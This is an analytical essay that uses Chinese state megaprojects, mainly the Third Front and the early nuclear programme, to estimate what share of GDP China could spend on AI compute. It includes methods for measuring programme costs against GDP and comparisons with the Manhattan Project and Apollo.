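# Chinese state megaprojects as evidence on how much China could spend on AI compute

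## The question, and how to measure a programme's share of GDP

Since the 1950s China's government has several times put a large part of the country's money, equipment and skilled labour into a single programme. These programmes have moved heavy industry inland, developed nuclear weapons, built a national high-speed rail network and financed a domestic chip industry. AI forecasters study them because the most capable AI models depend on AI compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power used to train and run them. Firms would buy a lot of this equipment without state help, but a government that thought AI important enough could buy, or make firms buy, much more.

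The question is what share of China's gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the country produces in a year) the state could spend each year on a national AI effort, and for how long, if Beijing decided on one. A national AI effort here means a programme in which the Chinese state directs or pays for AI computing on a far larger scale than firms would choose alone. The length of time matters because a state can sustain a rate of spending for two years that it could not sustain for ten, and because AI chips fall behind newer ones within a few years, so the buyer has to keep buying.

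Four Chinese programmes supply most of the evidence. The Third Front (1964 to 1980) aimed to build a second industrial base deep in the interior, out of reach of an American or Soviet attack. Two Bombs, One Satellite (1955 to 1970) aimed to give China nuclear weapons, missiles to carry them and a satellite in orbit. The high-speed railway programme (2004 to present) set out to build fast passenger lines between the large cities, which would also free the older tracks for freight. Since 2014, the state has used the national semiconductor funds to buy stakes in chip firms so that China will depend less on foreign suppliers.

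### Why past programmes, and why GDP

The four programmes form a reference class, a set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how a new case will go. A forecaster could instead add up the chips, power stations and engineers that a plan would need, but that works badly when nobody outside the government has seen a plan, and it can work badly even for the people in charge. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, started with an estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009), a study for the US Congress, reports that it had cost $2.2 billion by 1946. An outsider's estimate based on the cost of earlier war industries might have been closer.

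Reference classes also have weaknesses. A list of famous megaprojects over-represents cases where the state was willing to pay, because it omits big programmes that governments considered and dropped. A past programme may also resemble the new one in cost but in little else. Stine's study, a response to calls for a "Manhattan Project" for energy, compared programmes by their funding, the threat behind them, the clarity of the goal and the customer for the technology. Apart from funding, energy research looked quite unlike the Manhattan Project or the Moon landings, because its goals conflicted and its products had to sell on a market. An AI programme would have to be compared with past megaprojects on these criteria too.

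Comparing spending from different decades requires a common scale, and the choice of scale can change the ranking. In Stine's figures, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each reached 0.4% of US GDP in their most expensive year, while federal energy research reached 0.1%. Energy research cost the most in total, at $118 billion in 2008 dollars, compared with $98 billion for Apollo and $22 billion for the Manhattan Project. Its share of GDP was lower because Washington spread the money over the 35 years after the 1973 oil shock and took it from a larger economy.

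Dividing a programme's spending by GDP adjusts for inflation and economic growth, so a Chinese programme of 1966 can be compared with one of 2026. Analysts already measure current AI spending this way. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes a June 2026 finding that the AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP. A share of GDP does not measure hardship, however. Farming and the other primary industries made up only 6.7% of Chinese output in 2025 but several times that share in the 1960s, and a country that spends most of its effort on feeding itself gives up more when it diverts 1% of GDP than a richer one does. This suggests that today's China could afford to spend a higher share than Mao's did. However, Mao's planners could hold down consumption by decree to a degree that their successors have not tried.

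### The measuring procedure

**Apollo's cost depends heavily on what is counted as part of the programme.** The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the direct costs of spacecraft, rockets and operations at $20.6 billion between 1960 and 1973. Ground facilities, salaries and overheads raise the total to $25.8 billion, and the Gemini flights and robotic lunar probes that prepared the way raise it to $28 billion. NASA's entire spending in those years was $49.4 billion. Stine, using an official NASA table, gives $19.4 billion for Apollo. All of these figures are defensible, and the largest is about two and a half times the smallest. A forecaster comparing programmes therefore needs to count the same kinds of cost for each.

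A programme's share of GDP also depends on whether running costs are included. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, found that 73% of the project's spending to the end of 1945 went on plant and the rest on operations. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, accounted for 4%. Most of the money went on building and running factories for uranium and plutonium, so the project was more like a data-centre programme than its reputation as a feat of physics suggests. For AI compute, the choice is whether to add electricity and staff to capital spending (capex), a firm's spending on long-lived assets such as servers and buildings.

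**Spending and GDP must cover the same years and use the same prices.** Dividing the Manhattan Project's $22 billion in 2008 dollars by 1940s GDP in the dollars of the time gives a share ten times too high. Smaller mismatches are harder to spot. For 1955, *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2002, Historical Tables* gives US GDP as $395.2 billion, while the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. gross domestic product, R&D* gives $425.5 billion, nearly 8% more. The budget series follows the government's fiscal year, which then ended in June, and it predates later revisions. Mao-era China is a bigger problem because its statisticians calculated net material product, a Soviet-style measure that left out most services, and reconstructed GDP for those years only later. The same spending is therefore a larger share of net material product than of GDP.

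**Compute two shares.** Let S be the programme's spending in a year and Y the country's GDP in that year, with years running from 1 to n. Then:

Peak-year share = the largest value of S ÷ Y in any single year

Average share = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ) ÷ (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Yₙ)

The peak-year share measures the programme's highest spending relative to GDP in any one year, and the average share measures the level the state sustained. The average is total spending divided by total GDP over the programme's years, which differs from the mean of the yearly shares. If a programme spends 2 in a year when GDP is 100 and 2 again when GDP has grown to 300, its average share is 4 ÷ 400, or 1%, while the mean of the two yearly shares is 1.3%. In a country that grows as fast as China has, this method gives more weight to the later years, when GDP is larger. The choice of first and last year also matters, since including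 many years of low spending lowers the average.

**Promised money should be counted separately from spent money.** Governments announce totals that take years to spend, and some of the money is never spent. A state investment fund usually announces its registered capital, the sum its owners have promised to pay in. If a fund announces 500 billion yuan and spends it evenly over ten years, it spends about 0.04% of China's present GDP a year, although the full sum is 0.36% of GDP. Even good budget records may not show the cash paid out. For example, the Planetary Society's Apollo figures are mostly obligations, the amounts that NASA had contracted to spend.

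**State money and company money should be counted separately.** China spent 3.93 trillion yuan on research and development in 2025, or 2.8% of GDP, and companies accounted for 77.4% of it, according to official statistics reported in *China now spends 2.8% of its economy on research* (2026). Public budgets for science and technology came to 1.32 trillion yuan, or 0.9% of GDP, so the 2.8% figure greatly overstates state effort. Adding the public budgets to the company figure could count some money twice, because a firm that receives a state grant may spend it on research and report it as its own. Counting both a state fund's purchase of shares in a chip maker and the factory built with the proceeds would also be double counting. Loans from state banks to state companies should be listed separately, because they are neither clearly public nor clearly private money.

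A measure of a programme's size should separate its total spending from its additional spending, which is what it adds beyond what would have been spent without it. For AI, the additional spending may be a small part of the total. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) imagine a US project that the government starts, that pools private firms' computing resources, and that costs a share of GDP like that of the Manhattan Project in the 1940s or the Apollo programme in the 1960s. At the higher of these two shares, the project would spend $244 billion a year. They also project that, on existing trends, AI hardware in the United States would cost about $230 billion a year without the project. Almost all of the project's budget would therefore replace spending that firms already planned. Pooling the firms' computing resources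 would still let one developer train larger models, but the project would add little to the national stock of chips.

### Shares of something else

Historians and officials often state a programme's size as a share of the government budget, or of investment, because those are the figures in the archives. Multiplying a programme's budget share by the budget's share of GDP gives the programme's share of GDP. In Stine's comparison, the Manhattan Project took 1.0% of federal spending in its peak year and Apollo took 2.2%, yet both come to 0.4% of GDP, because federal spending was roughly 40% of GDP during the war and about 18% in 1966. The budget shares alone would wrongly suggest that Apollo was more than twice as heavy a burden on the economy.

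Investment shares are even more misleading, because investment is only part of GDP. The usual Mao-era statistic is capital construction investment, which covers new plants, railways and other works, mostly paid for from the state budget. If capital construction is a tenth of GDP, a programme that takes half of it takes 5% of GDP. For later decades the common statistic is fixed-asset investment, which measures spending on building, equipment and land. It is broader than investment in the GDP accounts because it includes purchases of land and existing assets, which add nothing to output. In the mid-2010s reported fixed-asset investment was around 80% of GDP, while investment in the GDP accounts was less than half of GDP. So 2% of fixed-asset investment in those years was about 1.6% of GDP, and a programme that spent heavily on land used a smaller share of the country's output than its total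 spending would imply.

Costs from the planned economy are distorted whichever series is used, because the state set most prices and left many of them unchanged for years. It paid farmers little for grain and cotton and priced manufactured goods high, so farm output counts for less in the period's GDP than it would at market prices. This makes programmes that bought steel and machinery look larger as a share of GDP. In an invented example, a programme that costs 5 billion yuan in an economy of 150 billion has a share of 3.3%. If higher farm prices raised GDP to 180 billion, the share would fall to 2.8%.

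Unpaid labour has the opposite effect, because it makes a project's budget understate the real cost. Rural people built many of the railways, dams and roads of the Mao years while their communes fed them and credited them with work points, so the budget might include little or nothing for their labour. Suppose a railway cost the budget 1 billion yuan and used 300,000 of these workers for a year. At a notional wage of 400 yuan each, their labour would add 120 million yuan, or 12%, to the cost. Soldiers' labour and land taken without payment raise the true figure further. The price and labour effects partly cancel, but nobody knows by how much, so the evidence supports stating a Mao-era share to about one decimal place at most.

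### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

Berg and Ho start by scaling the peak spending of two programmes to the US economy of mid-2025, multiplying each programme's share of GDP by roughly $30.5 trillion. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, which is equivalent to about $122 billion. For Apollo's peak years they use 0.8%, or about $244 billion.

Berg and Ho's 0.8% covers all of NASA, though people often attach it to Apollo. Apollo alone received $3.0 billion in fiscal 1966, by Stine's account, and US GDP in that fiscal year was $754.2 billion, so its peak-year share was 0.4%, the same as the bomb's. Stine gives NASA's total funding in 1966 as $4.5 billion, or 0.6% of GDP. CBS News' *Apollo 11* puts NASA at roughly 4.4% of the federal budget in the same year, which implies about $6 billion and agrees with Berg and Ho's 0.8%. The two totals probably include different items.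 The 0.8%, the larger of the two American precedents, therefore includes NASA's satellites and aeronautics, and Apollo alone accounts for only half of it.

Averages over the full life of each project are much lower. The calculations below use Stine's programme costs, the Planetary Society's wider totals and the GDP series from the 2002 budget tables.

| Programme and period | Spending | GDP over the same years | Average share | Peak-year share |
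|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $2.2 billion | $977 billion | 0.23% | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $19.4 billion | $11,518 billion | 0.17% | 0.4% |
| Apollo with facilities and overheads, 1960–73 | $25.8 billion | $11,518 billion | 0.22% | – |
| All of NASA, 1960–73 | $49.4 billion | $11,518 billion | 0.43% | 0.6–0.8% |

Apollo's average is less than half its peak because spending rose and fell quickly. It was highest in 1966, three years before the first landing, when the rockets and spacecraft were still in development, and it fell while the astronauts were flying. The Planetary Society calls the peak level of spending unsustainable. A forecaster who assumed a government could hold Apollo's peak for fourteen years would be assuming more than twice what the United States spent.

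Measuring over a shorter period exaggerates the share in the same way. The Manhattan Project was spending $100 million a month by the middle of 1944, according to the official history *The Manhattan Project*. A full year at that rate would have come to nearly 0.6% of 1944 GDP, one and a half times the peak-year share. Sources disagree on the peak year. Stine's table gives 1946, while Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives 1944, which fits the building schedule better. GDP differed by less than 7% between those two years, so the share is nearly the same whichever year's GDP is used.

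Another, cruder mistake is to divide a programme's entire cost by one year's GDP. The investor Tunguz, in a table comparing AI infrastructure with earlier American mobilisations, lists the Manhattan Project at 0.9% of GDP in 1945. That is about what this method gives, and it is more than double the project's peak-year share and roughly four times its average share.

Converting a share of GDP into an amount of computing requires several more assumptions. Berg and Ho suppose that the project spends $244 billion a year for three years, a fifth of it on things other than hardware. They assume that each year's chips do 30% more work per dollar than the last, and that the developer then runs all the chips for 100 days at 40% of their rated speed, using a low-precision number format that doubles the rate. These assumptions give a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, several thousand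 times what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Only the annual spending figure is based on historical evidence. The other numbers rest on the prices that American buyers pay for Nvidia's chips, and a Chinese programme would face different prices.

### China's GDP and the exchange rate

China's GDP in 2025 was 140.19 trillion yuan, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The figure is preliminary, but recent revisions have been small. In its *Announcement of the National Bureau of Statistics on the Final Verification* (2025), the bureau cut GDP for 2024 by 101.8 billion yuan, or less than 0.1%, to 134.81 trillion. The full-year figure for 2026 won't be available until early 2027, so shares for 2026 have to use 2025 GDP, which makes them slightly too high. GDP in current prices grew about 4% between 2024 and 2025. If it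 grows as much again, a share calculated as 1.00% would actually be 0.96%.

The exchange rate is a larger source of error. It averaged 7.14 yuan to the dollar in 2025, but the yuan has risen since. Xinhua's *Chinese yuan strengthens to 6.7052 against USD Thursday* (2026) reported an official central rate of 6.7052 on 3 December 2026. That was the yuan's strongest since July 2022, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Yuan Strengthens Against US Dollar to Hit 4.5-Year High* (2026). All conversions from here on use 6.7 yuan to the dollar, which makes China's 2025 GDP $20.9 trillion, compared with $19.6 trillion at the 2025 average. Shares of GDP are the same at any exchange rate if spending and output are both in yuan.

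Dollar figures suit the part of a programme that buys imported chips or competes with foreign buyers for them. But they understate how much construction, power equipment and engineers' time the yuan buys in China. For example, China's research spending is well below America's in dollars, but by one estimate that ChinaTechNews cites, the two are roughly equal after adjusting for local prices.

Each tenth of a percent of China's GDP is 140 billion yuan, or about $21 billion. A Chinese programme with the Manhattan Project's peak-year share of GDP would spend about 560 billion yuan ($84 billion) a year. One with NASA's 0.8% share would spend about 1.1 trillion yuan ($167 billion) a year, and one with Apollo's average share would spend about $35 billion.

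## The Third Front, 1964 to 1980: moving industry inland for war

Between 1965 and 1980 China put nearly 5% of its GDP into factories, mines, railways and power stations in its mountainous interior. That is about twelve times the share of US GDP spent on the Manhattan Project in its most expensive year, and China kept up this spending for sixteen years while still a poor farming country. None of the other three programmes took nearly as large a share of GDP, so the Third Front sets the upper end of the reference class. Its cost needs checking, because a leading history of the programme gives a total only one-tenth as large.

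### The decision of 1964

Before the Third Front, China's planners intended to put food, clothing and everyday goods first, according to Yang Jisheng (楊繼繩, 2016) in *文革期間的國民經濟* ("The National Economy during the Cultural Revolution"). These priorities were set out in a draft Third Five-Year Plan for 1966 to 1970, which the Communist Party's Central Committee (中共中央, 1964) circulated on 2 May 1964. The draft would have sent 70% of investment to the coast and 20% to inland regions, according to a Chinese account that the economist Barry Naughton (1988) cites in *The Third Front*. The economy was still recovering from the Great Leap Forward, an industrialisation drive that began in 1958 and led to a famine that killed around 30 million people, and the draft forecast that the recovery would be complete in 1965.

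Mao Zedong disliked the draft. Covell Meyskens's *Mao's Third Front* traces his objection to an army General Staff report of April 1964, which found that most of China's industry stood in fourteen big coastal cities, within easy reach of an air raid or nuclear strike. Meyskens's shorter essay, *The Third Front Campaign*, describes a meeting on 27 May at which Mao told Deng Xiaoping and other leaders to divide the country into three zones. The First Front was the coast, the Second Front lay behind it, and the Third Front covered central and western China, where the state would secretly build a complete industrial base, from fuel and steel to machine tools and advanced weapons. Marukawa's *中国の「三線建設」（I）* ("China's Third Front Construction", 1993) says the aim was to let China fight a long war even if an attack destroyed industry on the coast and in the northeast.

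Mao saw both the United States and the Soviet Union as enemies. The United States had bases from South Korea to the Philippines and was sending more forces to Southeast Asia. The Soviet Union, until recently an ally, had 200,000 troops on China's northern border. China's nuclear weapons programme, which ran alongside the Third Front, had not yet produced a bomb.

Deng and other leaders feared another Great Leap, so they offered only surveys and plans for a few projects. They changed their minds in August 1964, when the United States bombed North Vietnam after the Tonkin Gulf incident, a reported clash between American and North Vietnamese vessels. *波澜壮阔建三线 重庆工业挺“脊梁* (2024), a *Chongqing Daily* (重庆日报) feature on the city's industry, dates the proposal for a weapons complex around Chongqing to 5 September. A planning group was at work six days later, and the Central Committee approved its plan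 on 21 February 1965.

Historians disagree about how willingly China's leaders backed the programme. Naughton wrote in 1988 that it had broad support among them. Meyskens, who had newer documents, argues that Mao used the international tension to overcome his colleagues' resistance, and that they gave way only after the Gulf of Tonkin incident. Mao also bypassed them in January 1965 by handing the Five-Year Plan to a new "small planning committee" under the oil minister, Yu Qiuli. If Meyskens is right, even Mao could not start a programme of this size without a foreign shock.

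### Two waves of building

The first wave, from 1964 to 1966, went mainly to the southwest. It centred on a steel town at Panzhihua, a coal and coke centre at Liupanshui and the Chongqing weapons complex. Planners also pushed ahead with three unfinished railways, begun in the 1950s, to link the capitals of Sichuan, Guizhou and Yunnan provinces. Sichuan's share of national investment rose from 7.5% in 1963–65 to 13.3% in 1966–70, according to figures Naughton collected.

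Mao then disrupted his own programme with the Cultural Revolution, his campaign against supposed enemies within the Party, which reached the construction sites in late 1966. By 1967 factional fighting had brought the State Planning Commission almost to a standstill, as Marukawa explains in *中国の「三線建設」（II）* (1993). National capital construction investment fell from 20.9 billion yuan in 1966 to 11.3 billion in 1968. The army restored order by sending officers into ministries, which gave it, and especially the defence minister Lin Biao, much more say over economic policy.

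Border clashes with the Soviet Union set off the second wave in 1969. Work continued in the southwest, while planners started hundreds of projects in central and northwestern China. This push faded in 1972, after China's rapprochement with the United States made a great-power war less likely. Naughton's 1988 article therefore dates the programme from 1964 to 1971. But according to Meyskens, about a third of the national construction budget still went to unfinished Third Front projects until the late 1970s. Most Chinese sources date the end of the programme to 1980.

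### How the state moved money, factories and people

During the Great Leap, the central government had let local officials launch industrial projects, with disastrous results. For the Third Front, it gave central planners sole authority. They chose the sites, allocated the money and ordered ministries and factories elsewhere to supply equipment. Their rule was to build plants near mountains, dispersed and hidden, in caves if necessary. Because they were in a hurry, they also favoured places close to an existing railway.

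The state moved nearly 400 enterprises inland from coastal cities, and many of the people who went with them were among the best in their trades. Naughton, in *The “Third Front” after Sixty Years* (2024), says top workers at the Changchun No. 1 Autoworks, the country's only real car plant, competed for places at the new No. 2 Auto Works in the hills of Hubei. Some of China's most sophisticated machinery also went to the Third Front. Naughton concludes that the programme's economic cost was higher than the number of workers and machines suggests, because it took those that other industries could least replace.

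About 15 million people took part. Around a million came from the cities and the rest from the countryside, usually as temporary workers. A project might pay 32 yuan a month for a rural labourer, who kept about 6 yuan after the village authorities took their share. That was still good money for someone who otherwise earned 11 to 15 yuan a year. So the budget covered part of the rural labour, at a wage the state had set. The early recruits slept in tents or in the open and ate meat about once a month.

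### Panzhihua and the Chengdu–Kunming railway

The Panzhihua steelworks shows how one project required others. Surveyors had found iron ore at Panzhihua during the Second World War, when the Nationalist government retreated to Sichuan, but the site was remote. Mao's remarks of 27 May 1964 are titled "Build up Panzhihua, and the transport, coal and power connected to it". The steelworks needed coal from Guizhou, electricity, and a railway through some of the most difficult terrain in China.

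Work on the 1,100-kilometre railway between Chengdu and Kunming began in 1958, during the Great Leap, got almost nowhere, and resumed in 1964. Meyskens (2015), in *Third Front Railroads and Industrial Modernity in Late Maoist China*, counts 991 bridges and 427 tunnels, which make up 40% of the line. Some 734,000 people worked on it between 1964 and its completion in 1970, including about 360,000 soldiers of the army's Railway Corps and 341,000 members of rural militias. The first American transcontinental railroad was nearly three times as long but never had more than 100,000 workers. Trucks, cement and drills were scarce, so militiamen carried supplies over the mountains and cut into hillsides with hand tools.

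Some 2,100 workers died in the rush to build the line, and engineers later had to rebuild many sections to correct design errors. When the state built a modern line between the two cities, it abandoned about a quarter of the original route. Other railways had similar trouble in the second wave, when officials ordered crews to survey, design and build at the same time. The line from Xiangfan to Chongqing, which took 1.3 million workers, opened in 1973 but was not ready for regular use until 1979.

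Panzhihua became one of the programme's successes, a large steel city where there had been almost nothing. But two other steelworks were still shipping mainly unfinished iron two decades after the programme began. In 1985 Jiuquan, in the northwest, produced 620,000 tons of pig iron but only 5,900 tons of steel, according to Naughton. Shuicheng, in Guizhou, produced 500,000 tons of iron and 35,000 tons of steel.

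### Was the cost 20.5 billion yuan or 205 billion?

Meyskens's book puts the cost of the Third Front at 20.5 billion yuan. Yang, drawing on the Chinese historian Chen Donglin, puts capital construction investment in the Third Front regions at 205.268 billion yuan from 1965 to 1980. In Chinese, the second figure is written as 2,052.68 *yi* (one *yi* is 100 million). The two figures start with the same digits but differ by a factor of ten, so somebody probably misplaced a decimal point when converting *yi* into billions. Meyskens cites a 1991 volume by the State Council office that oversaw the restructuring of the Third Front, which may be the original source of both figures.

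The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Investment in Capital Construction and Innovation* lists the national total for each year, and the totals for 1965 to 1980 add up to 526.2 billion yuan. GDP over the same years, from the bureau's *Gross Domestic Product* table, adds up to 4,305 billion yuan.

| Test, 1965–80 | If the cost was 205.3 billion yuan | If the cost was 20.5 billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
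| Share of national capital construction | 39.0% | 3.9% |
| Average share of GDP | 4.8% | 0.5% |

Only the larger figure fits the "nearly 40 per cent" of the construction budget cited throughout the literature, including in *Afterlives of the Third Front* (2024) and Meyskens's own work. It also reproduces Yang's percentage, 39.01%, to the second decimal. This match checks the arithmetic more than it provides independent evidence, since Chen or his source presumably divided by the same official series.

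Other evidence also suggests that the Third Front cost more than 20.5 billion yuan. Meyskens writes that it cost more than the First Five-Year Plan and the Great Leap combined, and national capital construction came to 26.9 billion yuan in just the first year of the Leap, 1958. In 1982 Naughton came across a Chinese economist's complaint that the country had wasted 100 billion yuan on the Third Front, about five times the 20.5 billion figure.

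### The share of GDP, year by year

The average share is therefore 4.8%. No source gives the Third Front's spending for each year, but Yang reports that it took 49.43% of capital construction from 1966 to 1970. The last column below applies that percentage to every year, so its figures are rough.

| Year | Capital construction (billion yuan) | GDP (billion yuan) | Capital construction as share of GDP | Third Front as share of GDP, at 49.43% |
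|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 20.9 | 186.8 | 11.2% | 5.5% |
| 1967 | 14.0 | 177.4 | 7.9% | 3.9% |
| 1968 | 11.3 | 172.3 | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| 1969 | 20.1 | 193.8 | 10.4% | 5.1% |
| 1970 | 31.3 | 225.3 | 13.9% | 6.9% |
| 1966–70 | 97.6 | 955.6 | 10.2% | 5.0% |

The five-year total is reliable, but the figures for single years are guesses. If the Third Front took 40% to 60% of capital construction in 1970, it took 5.5% to 8.3% of GDP that year. Its share may also have peaked in 1971, when capital construction reached 14.0% of GDP. About 7% of GDP is a reasonable estimate for the peak year.

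Third Front spending hardly fell as a share of GDP when the threat of war receded. Excluding 1966–70, it came to 157 billion yuan, or 4.7% of GDP, over 1965 and the 1970s. The Third Front regions were getting a smaller part of the construction budget by then, but the budget had grown faster than the economy. Half-built railways and steelworks also still needed money, so a government that commits to a programme like this may find it expensive to stop.

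These shares are calculated from the reconstructed Mao-era GDP series that Chinese statisticians and a Japanese university compiled in the 1990s (Joint SSBC - Hitotsubashi University Team, 1997). Any error in the series is small compared with the tenfold disagreement about cost.

A bigger problem is that the 205 billion covers all capital construction in the Third Front regions, including schools, power lines and factories that the state would have built there anyway. The abandoned draft plan gives a rough idea of how much that was. It would have sent 20% of investment to inland regions and 10% to "intermediate" ones, whereas the Third Front regions actually received 49% in 1966–70. The programme's additional spending in the interior was therefore 19% to 29% of national capital construction, or 2% to 3% of GDP, depending on whether the intermediate areas count as inland. This range is approximate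 because the boundaries of the regions may not match exactly.

Most of that money came out of other investment. Capital construction rose from 9.9% of GDP in 1964 to an average of 12.2% over the following sixteen years. That is an increase of a little over 2% of GDP, but the Third Front regions absorbed nearly 5%. Much of the difference came at the expense of investment on the coast.

The total excludes running costs, operating losses, and the hidden arms plants that coastal and central provinces built for themselves, known as the Small Third Front. Yang adds that the state forced civilian factories to make weapons and other military goods regardless of expense, and that neither the defence budget nor any other account recorded what this cost.

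About a quarter of the Third Front's money, or 1.2% of GDP, went to factories making war materiel. The rest paid for the steel, coal, electricity and transport that those factories would need in a war. The programme was closer to a national investment policy than to a single technological project. Its total of 4.8% of GDP is therefore good evidence of how far a state could redirect investment, but poor evidence of what it would spend on one technology.

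### What the money bought

A lot of the Third Front investment produced nothing usable. According to Yang, Third Front projects had completed and handed over fixed assets worth 114.5 billion yuan by 1980, compared with 341 billion for the whole country. By these figures, each yuan invested in the Third Front produced 0.56 yuan of working assets, compared with 0.71 elsewhere. At the rate achieved elsewhere, the Third Front would have left China with about 30 billion yuan more in plant and railways.

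The Third Front regions turned the smallest share of investment into finished assets in 1966–70, when spending rose fastest. The share was 46.7%, compared with 62.2% nationally during the Great Leap, and it recovered to 55.8% in 1971–75. Beijing could increase construction budgets faster than it could supply engineers and cement, so the low share looks like a sign of an absorption limit, the point at which more money stops buying more output because skills or equipment are short.

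Naughton concluded in 1988 that the Third Front did more lasting damage to China's development than the disruption of the Cultural Revolution, and he has not softened that view. In his 2024 essay he writes that many of the plants produced nothing, that others turned out tiny hand-assembled batches, and that the facilities never provided any concrete military benefit. By his account, the money would have produced more on the coast, which already had suppliers, skilled workers and railways.

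According to Yang, each 100 yuan of investment raised national income by 32 yuan during the First Five-Year Plan, but by only 19.6 yuan during the Cultural Revolution decade. Had the earlier rate held, the country would have produced an extra 500 billion yuan over the decade, more than a fifth of its GDP. The Third Front accounts for only some of that loss, which also includes the effects of factional fighting, bad management and the persecution of engineers.

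Economists have since measured what the plants did for the places that received them. Fan and Zou (2017), in *Industrialization from Scratch*, compared 73 prefectures, all inside the Third Front region, leaving out provincial capitals and towns that were already fairly urban in 1964. They used employment in large and medium-sized factories in 1985 as a measure of how much investment each place had received, and asked whether it predicted the size of private manufacturing in 2004. In simplified form, they estimated:

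Private manufacturing's share of jobs in 2004 = β × (large plants' share of jobs in 1985) + controls

The controls include steep terrain and a nearby railway, which planners looked for, as well as population density, urbanisation and early industry. The estimated β is 1.6, meaning that a prefecture where the plants employed one more worker in every hundred in 1985 had 1.6 percentage points more of its workforce in private manufacturing two decades later. This is a large effect, since the average share was only 2.7%.

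Planners might still have picked places with good prospects that the controls don't capture. Fan and Zou therefore ran a second test based on when railways were built. Places that got a railway slightly too late received few plants, although they had previously looked much like places that got one in time. This test gave a β of 2.1. They also found that local private firms were about 10% more productive and manufacturing wages about 3% higher. The result held when they counted only very small firms, which are unlikely to be privatised state factories. An earlier railway could have helped private firms directly, which would inflate the estimate, but the two methods gave fairly similar results.

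Comparing Third Front prefectures with one another cannot show whether the country gained, because it does not show what the same money would have produced in Shanghai. Fan and Zou therefore built a model of the national economy, in which moving investment inland raises national output only if spillovers are stronger in poor places. They found that spillovers were equally strong in richer and poorer prefectures, and that the region was less productive than the rest of China. They conclude that the Third Front probably helped its own residents but reduced national output. This supports Naughton's main point but contradicts any claim that the factories brought the region no lasting benefit.

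Meyskens makes the best case for the Third Front, arguing that Beijing was preparing for war, so the programme should not be judged by growth. The railways in particular kept their value. The programme added over 8,000 kilometres of track, 55% of all the railway China built between 1965 and 1980, and raised the west's share of the national network from 19% to 35%. By 1980 freight in the west had quadrupled. Mines along the new southwestern lines supplied the region with coal and iron and also sent coal to Hunan, Guangxi and Guangdong.

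Meyskens's evidence is weaker on the military side. Only one of the major lines was finished before 1970, and more than half were not working until after 1973, when the threat had eased. If the Americans or Soviets had invaded when Mao most feared it, the railways would have been of little use. Meyskens also concedes that he lacks the data for a cost-benefit analysis, so his freight figures cannot refute Naughton's argument that track in the east would have added more to GDP. They do show that the transport part of the programme was much more useful in the long run than the hidden machine shops.

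### After 1980: closures, moves and conversions

When Deng Xiaoping's government shifted its focus back to the coast, it had to decide what to do with more than a thousand poorly located industrial projects. A 1984 State Council report found only 48% of them worth developing further. According to Yang, officials closed some of the weaker plants, merged others, gave some new products to make and moved some to cities. Meyskens's claim that the state abandoned the other 52% therefore seems too strong. Many workers fared badly, and in December 2002 Yang saw several hundred of them force their way into the Guizhou Party headquarters to demand a settlement.

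The No. 2 Auto Works made very few trucks in its mountain valleys. It eventually moved to Wuhan and formed joint ventures with foreign carmakers, the first with Peugeot. A military electronics complex in Guizhou moved many of its firms to the suburbs of the provincial capital. It also opened offices in Shenzhen, the new export zone next to Hong Kong, and helped found the electronics industry there. Between 1979 and 1982 the army sent 20,000 of its construction engineers to Shenzhen. Ren Zhengfei, who founded Huawei in the city, had also worked on the Third Front.

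Naughton regards this as one of the better parts of China's reforms, because the government kept teams of skilled people together and gave them more useful work. It also means that part of the programme's value lay in people and machines that could be moved, whereas a steelworks or a tunnel could be useful only where it was built.

### What made so high a share possible

The state budget paid for 89% of capital construction in 1966–70, so planners could redirect investment by instruction, without persuading banks or firms. That share fell to 54% in 1980 and 12% in 1999, which matters for whether China could repeat a programme of this size.

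The Third Front also held down living standards. State employees earned an average of 652 yuan a year in 1965 and 605 in 1976, while shop prices barely moved. But consumption per person rose from 125 to 161 yuan, about as fast as GDP per person. Planners kept people close to their low starting level rather than making them steadily poorer, and put 31% to 34% of national income into investment from 1970 to 1975.

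Even so, spending had a limit, which the leadership had reached in 1960, when capital construction rose to 27% of GDP in the middle of the famine. During the Third Front, this share never passed 14%. The planners who drew up the programme had lived through 1960, and several had argued in 1964 for spending much less.

Fear of invasion helped drive spending on the Third Front. Spending rose after the Gulf of Tonkin incident in 1964 and again after the 1969 border clashes with the Soviet Union, and construction became less urgent after Nixon visited Beijing in 1972.

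## Two Bombs, One Satellite, 1955 to 1970: a small programme with first call on scarce talent

Building the atomic bomb took a little under 1% of China's GDP between 1955 and 1964, about a fifth of the share that the Third Front later took. Fear of attack drove both programmes, but the bomb, the missiles and the satellite needed far fewer factories and workers than the Third Front. They needed scientists, engineers and high-grade materials. China was very short of all three, and the leadership gave the bomb, missile and satellite projects first choice of them.

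### From the decision to the satellite

The United States threatened China with nuclear weapons during the Korean War and again during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55. Mao called the bomb a "paper tiger" in public but wanted one. On 15 January 1955 he and other Party leaders heard reports on China's uranium finds and approved a weapons programme, according to *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), a history based on Chinese and Russian archives.

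The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had tried to talk Mao out of it a few months earlier, arguing that China needed the money for development and already had Soviet protection. He offered a small research reactor instead. In 1957, after Mao backed him in a leadership struggle, Khrushchev agreed to help with the weapons themselves. Moscow promised enrichment equipment, missiles and a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints. Between 1955 and 1959 it sent 233 experts to help design and build the nuclear industry. It also sent two trainloads of R-2 rockets and related equipment. The Soviet army had already retired the R-2, an improved version of the German V-2.

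Soviet help ended after Mao shelled an island held by Taiwan in 1958 without consulting Moscow, and Khrushchev began to fear that China would drag him into a war. He withheld the teaching model in June 1959, and the last Soviet nuclear specialists left in August 1960, taking important blueprints with them. By then China had completed nine of the 30 nuclear projects Moscow had promised to support.

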